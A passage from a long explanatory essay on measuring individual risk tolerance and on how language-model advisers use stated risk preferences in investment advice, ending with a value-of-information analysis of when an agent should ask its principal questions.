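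With a menu of gambles, a person makes only one choice. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked people how much of 100,000 euros they would put into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. Each amount is a different gamble. For example, investing 40,000 leaves the person with either 140,000 or 80,000. If the money is all they own, someone with a γ of 1 should invest 50,000 and someone with a γ of 3 about 16,000.

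The survey's simplest question asks people whether they are generally "fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them, and they rate themselves from 0 to 10. It doesn't mention money or probabilities. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) reports that all but 72 of the 22,019 adults in the sample answered. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

To check whether these ratings predicted actual choices, Dohmen and colleagues had another 450 people rate themselves and then, more than twenty minutes later, make twenty choices between a lottery and a safe amount. The lottery offered an even chance of 300 euros or nothing, while the safe amount rose from 0 to 190 euros. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the money. People with higher ratings required larger safe amounts to give up the lottery, even after the researchers controlled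 for age, sex, income and other characteristics. In the main survey, household heads who scored one standard deviation higher on a similar rating for financial risk were about a third more likely to live in a household that owned shares.

### Real and imaginary money

Questionnaires rarely involve real money, so it matters whether people know what they would do if the money were real. Holt and Laury tested this by multiplying every prize by twenty. Their participants, mostly students, chose the safer lottery an average of 5.2 times at the original stakes, 4.9 times when the larger prizes were imaginary, and 6.0 times when they were real. Of the 93 people who faced both the imaginary and the real larger prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious.

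Holt and Laury also multiplied the prizes by ninety for a group of 18 people. Lottery A now paid $180 or $144, and lottery B paid $346.50 or $9. On average, people chose A, the safer lottery, 5.3 times with imaginary money and 7.2 times with real money. Six of the 18 chose A until B was certain to pay $346.50.

Critics pointed out that participants had always made the small choices before the large real ones, which might have affected the results. Holt and Laury replied in 2005 with a second paper, also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, in which 168 students each saw only one version of the list. Multiplying the prizes by twenty raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the prizes were real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when they were imaginary. So people predicted their own behaviour well for stakes of a few dollars, but underestimated how cautious they would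 be with more. An agent that asks a client to imagine gambling with 100,000 may therefore overestimate the client's risk tolerance.

The same experiments cast doubt on using one γ for every decision. Someone with a constant γ would switch lotteries at the same point whatever the stakes, but these participants didn't. Holt and Laury fitted a curve on which γ rises from about 0.3 for a prize of $2 to about 1.2 for a prize of $180. If we extend the curve to 100,000, γ reaches an absurd 96, and a client that cautious would value an even chance of 150,000 or 70,000 at only about 70,700. The curve describes choices over a few hundred dollars well, but an agent can't use it to infer how much risk someone would take with their life savings.

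### Whether the methods agree

If lotteries and self-ratings measure the same attitude, people who look bold on one should look bold on the other. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) describes the most thorough single test, the Basel–Berlin study. In it, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a full day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. These included self-ratings, counts of risky activities such as smoking and gambling, and behavioural tasks, mostly lotteries and games for money. After six months, 109 of the participants took the tests again.

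*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people from long-running surveys. The table gives average correlations between different measures of the same kind, along with two figures for reliability. Frey and colleagues report retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate the share of the differences between people that is not due to random error.

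| Kind of measure | Agreement (Frey) | Retest after six months (Frey) | Agreement (Bagaïni) | Reliability (Bagaïni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Counts of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Lotteries and games | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.08 is close to useless for an agent. If scores follow a bell curve, the bolder of two people in one game will also be the bolder in another about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lotteries and games predict self-ratings no better, with an average correlation of 0.06 in Frey and colleagues' study.

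Noise does not seem to fully explain why the measures disagree. The gap between tasks and self-ratings remained when Frey and colleagues corrected for noise, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Pedroni and colleagues called the problem "the risk elicitation puzzle" in a companion paper on the same 1,507 people. According to the Basel-Berlin Risk Study's summary, they modeled how people made decisions in each task and found that people used different strategies in different tasks, with little pattern, and that even the models' estimates of a person's risk attitude disagreed from task to task. A game in which players pump up a balloon that could burst probably tests how they learn and when they get bored, as well as how they feel about risk.

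Self-ratings might agree with one another only because people have a flattering or mistaken view of themselves, but Frey and colleagues reply with evidence about impulsivity, a related trait. In a meta-analysis, people's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while the correlation for behavioural tasks was only about 0.1. *How people know their risk preference* (2020) proposes that people infer their attitude from their past experiences, which could explain why their answers are informative. Still, the average correlation between self-ratings and counts of actual risky activities was only 0.13 in the Basel–Berlin study, so self-ratings are at best a rough guide to what people do.

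### A stable attitude and an unstable answer

Frey and colleagues conclude that people do have a general attitude to risk. They found a single factor, similar to general intelligence in mental tests, that was common to many of the self-ratings and counts of risky activities. People's scores on it had a retest reliability of 0.85. Bagaïni and colleagues question whether the various measures capture one thing at all. Frey and colleagues' model explained only 31% of the total variation, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. People do seem to have a stable general risk tolerance, but it is a modest part of what any one measure picks up.

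An agent would also have trouble measuring a person's risk tolerance with one question. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined repeated answers to single questions before giving them to language models. In an American survey of 3,712 households, 41% gave a different answer to a four-level question about financial risk two years later. The 2008 financial crisis happened between the two surveys, so some people's risk tolerance may really have changed. But a third of the 109 people in the Basel–Berlin retest also moved by two or more points on the 0–10 scale for financial risk, with no crisis between their answers. Across all 109, the correlation between the first and second answers was 0.54.

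A two-point difference in the rating can change a decision. Dohmen and colleagues give a rough conversion from the general 0–10 rating to γ. For someone with no other wealth, a rating of 0 corresponds to a γ of about 2.9, and each further point lowers γ by about 0.38. The earlier client, who owns nothing but the 100,000, should refuse an even chance of 150,000 or 70,000 if their γ is above 1.34. On this conversion, a client who answers 4 has a γ of about 1.4 and should refuse, while one who answers 5 has a γ of about 1.0 and should accept. Since 5 is the most common answer, many clients could get opposite decisions from an agent that asked them twice.

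### Money, health and everything else

A person's risk tolerance also varies by domain. Dohmen and colleagues asked people to rate their willingness to take risks in driving, money, sport, career and health, and the correlations between these ratings were mostly around 0.5. At that correlation, if one person is more willing than another to take risks with their health, they will also be more willing to take risks with money roughly two thirds of the time. People were least willing to take risks with money. Frey and colleagues also found separate factors for health, money, recreation, driving and work, in addition to the general factor.

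The general question was the best all-round predictor in the German survey. It helped predict who owned shares, played sport, was self-employed or smoked. But the question about a specific domain usually predicted behaviour in that domain better. The hypothetical investment of 100,000 euros predicted who owned shares, but not who smoked or was self-employed. For decisions about savings, an agent should therefore ask about financial risk, and it shouldn't apply the answer to medical decisions.

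Researchers have not developed risk-tolerance questions for many of the tasks an agent does. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted the measures they found into 14 domains, including gambling, insurance, drugs and driving. None of these domains concerns losing files or sending the wrong email. A person's general rating may help predict their attitude to these risks, but none of these studies tested whether people who rate themselves 8 out of 10 are less bothered by losing a folder.

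### How well people judge someone else

Human advisers can go beyond a questionnaire and get to know their clients. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, examined how closely advisers in Canada fit portfolios to their clients. The study used records of more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients from four financial institutions, including each client's risk tolerance, age, income, occupation, investment horizon and financial knowledge.

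Advisers responded to risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most tolerant held 80%. But all the recorded traits explained only 12% of the variation in this share between clients. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the most and least tolerant clients.

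Foerster and colleagues studied clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. This shift is hard to explain by advisers knowing their clients better than the form does, or by bold clients seeking out bold advisers. If both advisers had fitted the portfolio to the client, the second would have had little reason to change it.

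The advisers seem to have recommended what they liked themselves. In an earlier version of the study, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) could see the personal portfolios of over half the advisers. The risk an adviser took with their own money was by far the strongest predictor of the risk in their clients' portfolios. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers typically invest their own money much as they invest their clients', including in expensive funds. Removing commissions would not be enough to make advice fit the client, because many advisers sincerely believe in the portfolios they recommend.

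These records show what advisers recommended but not what they thought their clients wanted. An adviser may correctly see that a client is timid and still believe that everyone should own plenty of shares. So the Canadian results are strong evidence that advisers fit portfolios only loosely to their clients' attitudes, but weaker evidence that advisers misread those attitudes.

Relatives who decide for patients know them much better than an adviser knows a client, and they are trying to choose what the patient would want. Yet they were wrong in about a third of cases in the research that Sim and colleagues cite. A stranger could be right as often by always saying yes to a treatment that two thirds of patients want. Some of the relatives' mistakes are also about things other than risk. For example, a daughter may know that her father is willing to take risks but misjudge how much he would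 hate living on a ventilator.

### What each position gains and loses

Asking people about their risk tolerance works better than economists who distrust self-reports would expect. A broad self-rating takes seconds, nearly everyone answers it, and it predicts behaviour in several areas of life. Under ESMA's guidelines, however, firms should ask how much a client would accept losing instead of whether they are comfortable with risk. Both questions seem necessary. A rating of 7 helps to rank a client among other people, but an agent can't tell from it whether the client could stand to lose 20,000. Asking a question once is also less useful because people don't always answer it the same way.

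Buchak's cautious default applies until the agent knows the person's attitude, and a single rating is hardly enough to know it, since the rating may change by two points within a year. Holt and Laury's results also support caution when a lot is at stake, because that is when people's imagined choices are too bold, but they don't support anything close to the most cautious reasonable attitude. In Dohmen and colleagues' paid lottery, about 78% of people were risk-averse, but 13% were roughly neutral and 9% preferred to gamble. Since attitudes are partly stable, an agent that works for someone for years would also have little reason to keep using the default.

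The results are worst for agents that estimate risk tolerance from a few choices. Even in a laboratory, where researchers know all the odds and prizes, one risky choice is a poor predictor of the next, and someone's old trades and deletions are much messier evidence. Estimation looks more promising if the agent combines many signals. Frey and colleagues reached a reliability of 0.85 this way, but they had a day of each participant's time. An agent with only one answer should treat it as a hint. With a reliability of about 0.5, its best guess lies roughly halfway between the person's answer and the average. Even so, an agent would not have to be very accurate to fit portfolios to clients better than the Canadian advisers did.

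If people's answers move by two points out of ten, a menu with eleven settings is more precise than the answers, which gives developers who want to set the level a reason to keep their menus short. Clatterbuck and colleagues' five broad profiles look about as fine as the evidence allows. The Canadian clients paid 2.5% of their portfolio a year, yet how much risk they took depended heavily on their adviser's own taste. A developer could at least publish its level and apply it consistently. But users who pick their own setting are also answering a risk question, and some would pick differently next month. A single setting would also ignore the differences between domains, so a developer would need separate levels for money, health and files, and it would have almost no data for choosing the level for files.

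## What language models do with risk tolerance in investment advice

The Canadian advisers gave clients portfolios much like their own. Language models, which have no portfolios of their own, still show default attitudes to risk when nobody tells them how much risk to take.

### What models assume when nobody mentions risk

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models from 2024 the questionnaire that Charles Schwab publishes for investors. Each model answered it 100 times as "an individual investor", then again with one detail added, such as the investor's age. The risk score comes from five questions about the investor's knowledge, willingness to take risk, past investments, likely reaction to a loss, and preferred mix of risk and return. The table gives average scores, and a higher score means more risk.

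| Investor described as | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Risk-averse | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Risk-seeking | 39 | 34 | 39 |
| In their 20s | 30 | 24 | 23 |
| In their 50s | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Below-average wealth | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Above-average wealth | 30 | 31 | 31 |

Given no details about the investor, GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive on Schwab's scale, and Gemini and Llama scored as moderate. All three models' scores closely followed a stated attitude to risk, but they also depended heavily on wealth. Gemini and Llama scored lower as investors with below-average wealth than as risk-averse investors, partly because the questionnaire gives fewer points to people who know little about investing or have never owned shares. But the models' answers to the question about willingness to take risk also changed with wealth, so they seem to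 have treated the capacity to take risk as willingness to take it.

Newer models have default attitudes too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between portfolios described only by expected return and standard deviation. In one choice, the first portfolio offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the second 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. By the formula used earlier for portfolios, a person should prefer the second unless their γ is above about 4.7. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied between developers, so models from different developers chose different portfolios from the same options.

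These attitudes are only partly stable. Buchanan and Foster's models ranked portfolios consistently, but moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another, which could reverse a choice between two nearly tied options. The models also had to answer with a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step), so they had no chance to reason first. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that some models keep a similar attitude across tasks as different as steering a drone and choosing investments. But in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs, and positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points while barely changing the models'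 estimates of the odds.

A language model has some level of risk tolerance even if its developer doesn't choose one. Developers can set that level through training, at least for simple portfolio choices. Buchanan and Foster trained one open model to have specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched them. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training changed a model's risk preferences more reliably than prompt instructions did.

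A model's default attitude to risk matters because many people don't mention risk. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 950 American adults write requests to a language model about their finances. Only 40% of the requests for investment advice mentioned risk preference. The true share may be lower, because the researchers had told people to ask how to divide their savings between stocks and "safer options", which could have made them think about risk. GPT-5.2's advice led to an average of about 65% in stocks, with less for people over 45. In the March version of the paper, about a third of the model's replies didn't mention risk preference either.

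GPT-5.2 also used gender as a clue. Choukhmane and colleagues added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender, and the model recommended putting more in shares when the writer was labelled a man. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Labels for race made almost no difference. So the objection to estimating risk tolerance from group averages already applies to a widely used model, whether or not its developer intended it to make such estimates.

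King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* warns regulators and investors not to assume that a cautious model is a suitable one, and recommends testing each model separately at the level of individual clients. The research behind it used hypothetical cases, mainly about wealthy investors.

### How much one stated answer counts

When a client states a risk tolerance, models rely on it heavily. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other traits. They spread each trait evenly across its range and kept the traits almost uncorrelated so they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income. Four GPT models then divided each client's money among 20 investment products.

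To find out which traits drove the advice, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the advice from the client's traits. The surrogate gives each trait *j* a share *s*ⱼ of the total predictive weight. Their measure of feature concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

$$FC=\sum_j s_j^2$$

For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, the measure was 0.78, where 0.1 would mean that ten traits mattered equally and 1 that only one mattered. Self-reported risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight. Because the measure sums the squared weights, that trait alone contributed 0.882², or 0.778, and all the others together added almost nothing to the measure.

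Ross and Lo put the weight of stated risk tolerance at 57–88% in most models. Their detailed results for stocks range from 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 88.2% for GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 at 55.3%. The newer models used more of the client's profile. For example, the client's liquid assets best predicted how much cash GPT-5.4 recommended. When the models had to search the web first, the weight of risk tolerance in their advice on stocks fell to 80.8% for GPT-4o but rose to 62.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

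Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse" and argue that no suitable rule for choosing a portfolio could depend so much on one trait. That claim is too strong, because by the formula *w* = *m*/(γσ²), an adviser who knew a client's γ exactly would only need to know one other thing about the client, which is what they own or will earn elsewhere. Ross and Lo also cite a 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found the same reliance on stated tolerance, and considered it broadly appropriate.

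But a client's stated tolerance is only a rough guide to γ. Ross and Lo's more convincing complaint is that the models considered willingness and mostly neglected capacity, which suitability rules treat as a separate requirement. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language, and similarly found that they did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it. The advice also depended more on the model than on the country.

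Human advisers respond less than language models to what clients say about risk. In an experiment with invented investors, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues found that professional and lay advisers both adjusted their recommendations to the investor, but were also influenced by their own characteristics and portfolios (*Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*). In 2026 the same researchers compared such advisers with a language model, which responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance, according to Bakshi and colleagues. This doesn't show which response is better, but the model may be right to respond somewhat more strongly, because advisers who mix in their own taste for risk will respond too weakly to the client's.

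Models can also estimate risk tolerance from a description of a client. In a study summarised by the University of Zurich, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, both now old models, scored ten client cases 16 times each. In about half the cases, their scores did not differ significantly from those of bankers, who disagreed with each other more than the chatbots did. But the chatbots relied on general rules and often missed details specific to a client.

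### The same client on two occasions

Relying on a stated answer is risky because people often give a different one later. Bakshi and colleagues measured how much this affects advice. From the American household survey described earlier, they drew 800 households in which the same person had answered the risk question in 2007 and again in 2009. The question has four answers, from refusing all financial risk to taking substantial risk. In October 2026 they gave seven current models each household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007, together with one of the two answers, and asked what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in shares. Since everything else in the prompt stayed the same, any consistent difference between the two recommendations came from the risk answer.

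The "swing" in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between a household's two recommendations. As a control, Bakshi and colleagues gave the models the same prompt twice for 200 of the households.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, households that changed their answer | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
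| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models gave consistent replies when the prompt stayed the same, so randomness explains little of the swing. Telling them to act in the client's best interest, or writing the profile in the client's own voice, made little difference. The result also doesn't depend on the 2008 crisis, since the average swing was 11 to 18 points with the six-month Basel–Berlin ratings.

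A separate test covered the full 0–10 risk tolerance scale for 100 households. Depending on the model, the recommended stock allocation was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any client, whatever their age or wealth. Among real households with the same characteristics, the share of assets held in stocks rises only from about 26% to 37% across the scale. The models' recommendations vary much more with the rating than real holdings do, although real holdings aren't a standard for good advice.

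Bakshi and colleagues measured recommendations, not losses, but the earlier portfolio formula gives a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose a client with 100,000 has a γ of 3 throughout, and their two answers lead to recommendations 34 percentage points apart. If the ideal share lies somewhere between the two, following the worse recommendation is equivalent to losing between about 140 and 560 a year. Over thirty years, that loss is worth avoiding but wouldn't be ruinous.

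Younger clients received the least stable advice. The average swing was 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models limited how much older clients put into shares, so a bold answer had less effect on their advice. Poorer households also had larger swings, but mostly because they were younger.

### How far a noisy answer should move the advice

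Some swing is appropriate, since a client who has become bolder should get bolder advice. To work out how much, Bakshi and colleagues use a standard result from the theory of psychological tests. Suppose a client's answer *x* equals their true attitude *t* plus random noise. The answer's reliability, ρ, is the share of its variation that isn't noise, and the retest correlation estimates it. The adviser can also predict an answer *m* from facts such as the client's age and income. These predictions account for a share *R*² of the variation in answers.

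The best estimate of the client's attitude starts at *m* and moves part of the way towards the answer they gave:

$$\hat t=m+\lambda(x-m)$$

The gap *x* − *m* consists of a real difference between this client and others with the same facts, *t* − *m*, plus the noise. The fraction λ should equal the real part's share of the gap's variance. True attitudes have a variance of ρ var(*x*), and the facts already account for *R*² var(*x*) of it, which leaves (ρ − *R*²) var(*x*) for the real part. The variance of the whole gap is (1 − *R*²) var(*x*). Dividing one by the other gives

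$$\lambda=\frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

In the household survey, ρ was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33. If we number the answers from 1 to 4, a client whose facts predict a 2 but who answers 3 should count as about 2.33. If the client answers 2 next time, the estimate falls by about a third of a level, so the advice should change about a third as much as it would if we knew the client's risk tolerance had fallen by a full level.

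Without any useful facts about the client, *R*² is zero and λ equals the reliability, 0.47. An adviser who knows more about a client should give less weight to their answer, because the facts explain some of the real differences between people but none of the noise in their answers. What the answer adds to the facts is therefore noisier than the answer as a whole.

Applying this to a model requires knowing how it would respond to a noise-free answer. Bakshi and colleagues approximated this by telling the models that answers to the question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded to the client's answer almost exactly as strongly without this note as with it. Without the note, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly and Claude Sonnet 5.5 responded 77% as strongly, whereas an adviser that discounted the answer properly would respond 33% as strongly. By this benchmark, the models'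 responses were 2.4 to 3.3 times too strong.

The benchmark rests on five assumptions:

- An answer is the client's attitude plus noise that is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the client's age, income and other facts.
- The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The retest correlation measures the answer's reliability.
- A model that reads that the answer is very reliable responds to it without any discount.

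The fourth assumption is doubtful here because of the 2008 crisis. But the swings still look too large at higher reliabilities. At 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, they are 1.8 to 2.4 times the benchmark. At 0.8, which is higher than for any single question known to Bakshi and colleagues, six models' swings exceed the benchmark by 30% to 50%, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5's roughly match it.

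Nobody can check the fifth assumption from the models' replies alone. The benchmark exaggerates the problem if a model already discounts the answer and ignores the note, because the answer is then discounted twice. It understates the problem if the note makes a model rely on the answer more than it otherwise would. The benchmark also treats each model's own view of how attitude should affect advice as correct, so a model could match the benchmark and still recommend poor portfolios. The swings don't depend on any of these assumptions.

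### A warning, more questions, or one good question

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that the answers were not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different one a couple of years later. This reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. But it also changed the advice for clients who had given no sign of wanting a change. With the warning, the models recommended an average of 22% in shares to clients who had refused all financial risk, up from 4%. For clients who gave either of the two most risk-tolerant answers, the recommended percentage in shares fell by 6 to 8 points.

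The formula also moves extreme answers towards the middle, but it moves each client's answer towards what their own facts predict, and would raise average advice by only about 2 points. The models instead moved everyone towards a generic portfolio and gave more weight to age. A client who has refused all risk and gets a portfolio with 22% in shares can fairly complain that the adviser ignored them. A developer who wants to discount a client's answer would be safer calculating the discount in ordinary software, where someone can check it, and passing the result to the model.

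Three extra questions, about how likely the client would be to put money into a growth fund, a conservative stock and government bonds, did little better. The average swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points in six models, but the differences between clients shrank about as much. The advice became more cautious overall but not much better at distinguishing between clients. A better questionnaire might still help, because these questions were about particular products rather than repeated measures of one attitude. In theory, averaging three equally good versions of the original question would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73.

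The most effective remedy was to ask the client about the discrepancy. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 households whose earlier answer the model could see. In the first scenario, the client gave the same answer and confirmed it. In the second, the client gave an answer one level away. When the adviser asked about it, the client said they had misunderstood the statements and their attitude hadn't changed. In the third, the client gave the same new answer but said the change was deliberate.

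The unwanted swing is the difference in advice between the first two scenarios. It should be close to zero because the client's attitude is the same in both. The response to a deliberate change is the difference in advice between the first and third scenarios, which the adviser should preserve. The table gives averages for the seven models in percentage points.

| What the model had | Unwanted swing | Response to a deliberate change |
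|---|---|---|
| Only the new answer | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The client's reply to a clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| The same question and reply within one prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

A mistaken answer and a real change of mind look identical until someone asks about them, so the warning couldn't reduce the model's response to one without reducing its response to the other. The clarifying question distinguished the two, and it worked about as well when the model received the question and reply in a single prompt. This suggests that the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

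The test made asking easier than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the question and gave it to the adviser, so the test doesn't show whether a model would detect the discrepancy or ask about it unprompted. They also wrote the clients' replies, which were always clear. None of the scripted clients chose "uncertainty", one of the explanations the question offered, though many real people probably would. Others might defend their latest answer because they had just given it, or return to the old one because the adviser had reminded them of it. The question also relies on an earlier answer, which a new client hasn't given. The test does show that current models can use a clear answer properly.

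### Advisers that hold a conversation

An earlier study with human participants found that real conversations are messier. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people and gave each a written description of an investor to play. An adviser built on a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, asked them questions until it determined that it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes. The researchers then checked how many of the investor's three main preferences it had recorded correctly.

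On average, the model got 70% right, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. It did about as well as the expert with a growth investor and slightly worse than the expert with a conservative one. With the risk-taking investor, its accuracy fell to 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants misunderstood financial terms, and the model sometimes recorded preferences nobody had expressed, especially when a participant was unsure or contradicted themselves. One participant, for example, wanted shares both in consumer businesses that rise and fall with the economy and in companies that don't.

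These scores reflect preferences about things like industry and dividends as well as risk tolerance. The expert's figures rest on only three conversations per investor type. Today's leading models are also far more capable than the one in the study, so the study's findings about what happens after a bad interview are more likely than its scores to hold for them.

After the interview, participants discussed four companies with the adviser and ranked them as investments. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's ranking for the same investor, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With an adviser that knew nothing about the investor, the average correlation was 0.11. When the adviser had recorded more than half of the preferences correctly, it rose to 0.48. When the interview had failed, it was −0.23, so participants did worse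 than with an adviser that hadn't asked them anything.

Participants rated the adviser that used their preferences about the same as the one that didn't, except that they thought the adviser using their preferences gave better information. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, although their rankings after talking to the extroverted one were further from the expert's. A client's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an adviser has understood their risk tolerance.

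## When a question is worth asking

A bad interview can leave a client worse off than no interview, and even a good one takes time, so an agent needs a way to decide which questions to ask. The standard rule in decision theory is to ask when the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of the question. Decision theorists call that expected improvement the value of information. If *u(a)* is the utility of an action *a*, and *r* is the principal's reply, the value of asking is

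$$V=\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid r]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The first term is what the agent can expect if it hears the reply and then picks the best action. The second is what it can expect if it acts now. If no reply would change the agent's action, the question is worth nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose a safe action is worth 60 to anyone, while a risky one is worth 80 to a tolerant principal and 20 to a cautious one. The agent thinks the two types are equally likely. The risky action is worth 50 on average, so an agent that doesn't ask takes the safe action and gets 60. With a perfectly reliable answer, it would take the risky action for tolerant principals and the safe one for cautious principals, which averages 70. Asking therefore adds 10 on average, so the agent should ask when the burden of asking is less than 10.

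Real answers are less reliable. If the answer is right 75% of the time, a principal who claims to be tolerant has a 75% chance of being tolerant, and the risky action is worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. If the principal claims to be cautious, the agent takes the safe action, worth 60. The average is 62.5, so the question is worth only 2.5. The risky action is worth more than 60 only if the principal is more than two-thirds likely to be tolerant. An answer that is right less than two-thirds of the time is worth nothing, because the agent should take the safe action whatever the principal says.

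An agent that trusts a poor answer does even worse. If it took at face value an answer that was right 60% of the time, it would average 58, less than it would get without asking. This may be why failed interviews did harm in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment.

The risk question in the American household survey had a retest correlation of 0.47. If there were just two equally common types of people and they made independent mistakes, that correlation would mean each answer was right about 84% of the time. The question would then be worth about 5.3, roughly half as much as a perfect answer. Repeating a weak question can help even when asking it once is worth nothing. If two independent answers are each right 60% of the time and both point to tolerance, the agent can be 69% sure, which is just enough to justify the risky action and makes asking twice worth 0.4.

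The value of asking also depends on what the agent already believes. If it were 90% sure that the principal was tolerant, it would take the risky action without asking, and a perfect answer would add only 4. The question is worth most, about 13.3, when the agent is two-thirds sure, because it is then indifferent between the two actions. So an agent that can estimate someone's risk tolerance well has less reason to ask about it.

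All these calculations assume that the agent can compare a gain to a tolerant person with a gain to a cautious one. Expected utility theory doesn't provide that comparison, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices. If the agent multiplied the tolerant type's utilities by ten, the safe action would be worth 600 to them and the risky one 800. Across the two types, the risky action would average 410 and the safe one 330. The agent would then choose the risky action if it couldn't ask, although neither type's preferences had changed.

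One way to make the comparison is to convert each person's gains and losses into money, using certainty equivalents, and count every pound equally. Take again the client with 100,000 whose γ has a 75% chance of being 1 and a 25% chance of being 3. Without asking, the agent should refuse the even chance of 150,000 or 70,000. If it knew the client's γ, it would accept the gamble in the 75% case and gain the client about 2,500. Asking is therefore worth about 1,900 on average, which easily justifies a few minutes of the client's time.

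### Asking about the file or about the owner

The result is very different for a single file. Suppose, as before, that removing an unwanted file is worth 1 and losing a wanted one is worth −50, and the agent estimates a 1.5% chance that the owner wants the file. Deleting it is worth about 0.24 to a risk-neutral owner and −0.52 to one who weighs losses double. If the two types are equally likely, the agent should keep the file, and learning the owner's attitude is worth only about 0.12. Asking whether the owner still wants the file is worth about 0.99, eight times as much, because a clear answer removes the risk and makes the owner's attitude irrelevant.

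The owner's attitude to risk applies to many files, while a question about one file settles only that file. If removing an unwanted file is worth ten seconds of the owner's time, learning their attitude is worth about 1.2 seconds for one file and nearly ten minutes for 500 similar ones. Asking about each of the 500 files would take hours. An agent should ask about attitude when it faces many small decisions of the same kind, and about the file itself when that file could be important, such as a thesis. An investment agent can usefully ask only about attitude, because the client doesn't know whether shares will fall either.

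### Acting when every preference leads to the same choice

An agent can sometimes tell that a question is worthless without calculating anything. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, published in October, propose that an agent should act without asking if at least one action is acceptable under every preference the principal might have. If *Γ(p)* is the set of acceptable actions for someone with preferences *p*, the agent should act when

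$$\bigcap_p \Gamma(p)\neq\varnothing$$

In one example, four residents must choose an apartment to share. They have agreed that no one should get a very bad result, so they want the apartment whose lowest ranking from any resident is as high as possible.

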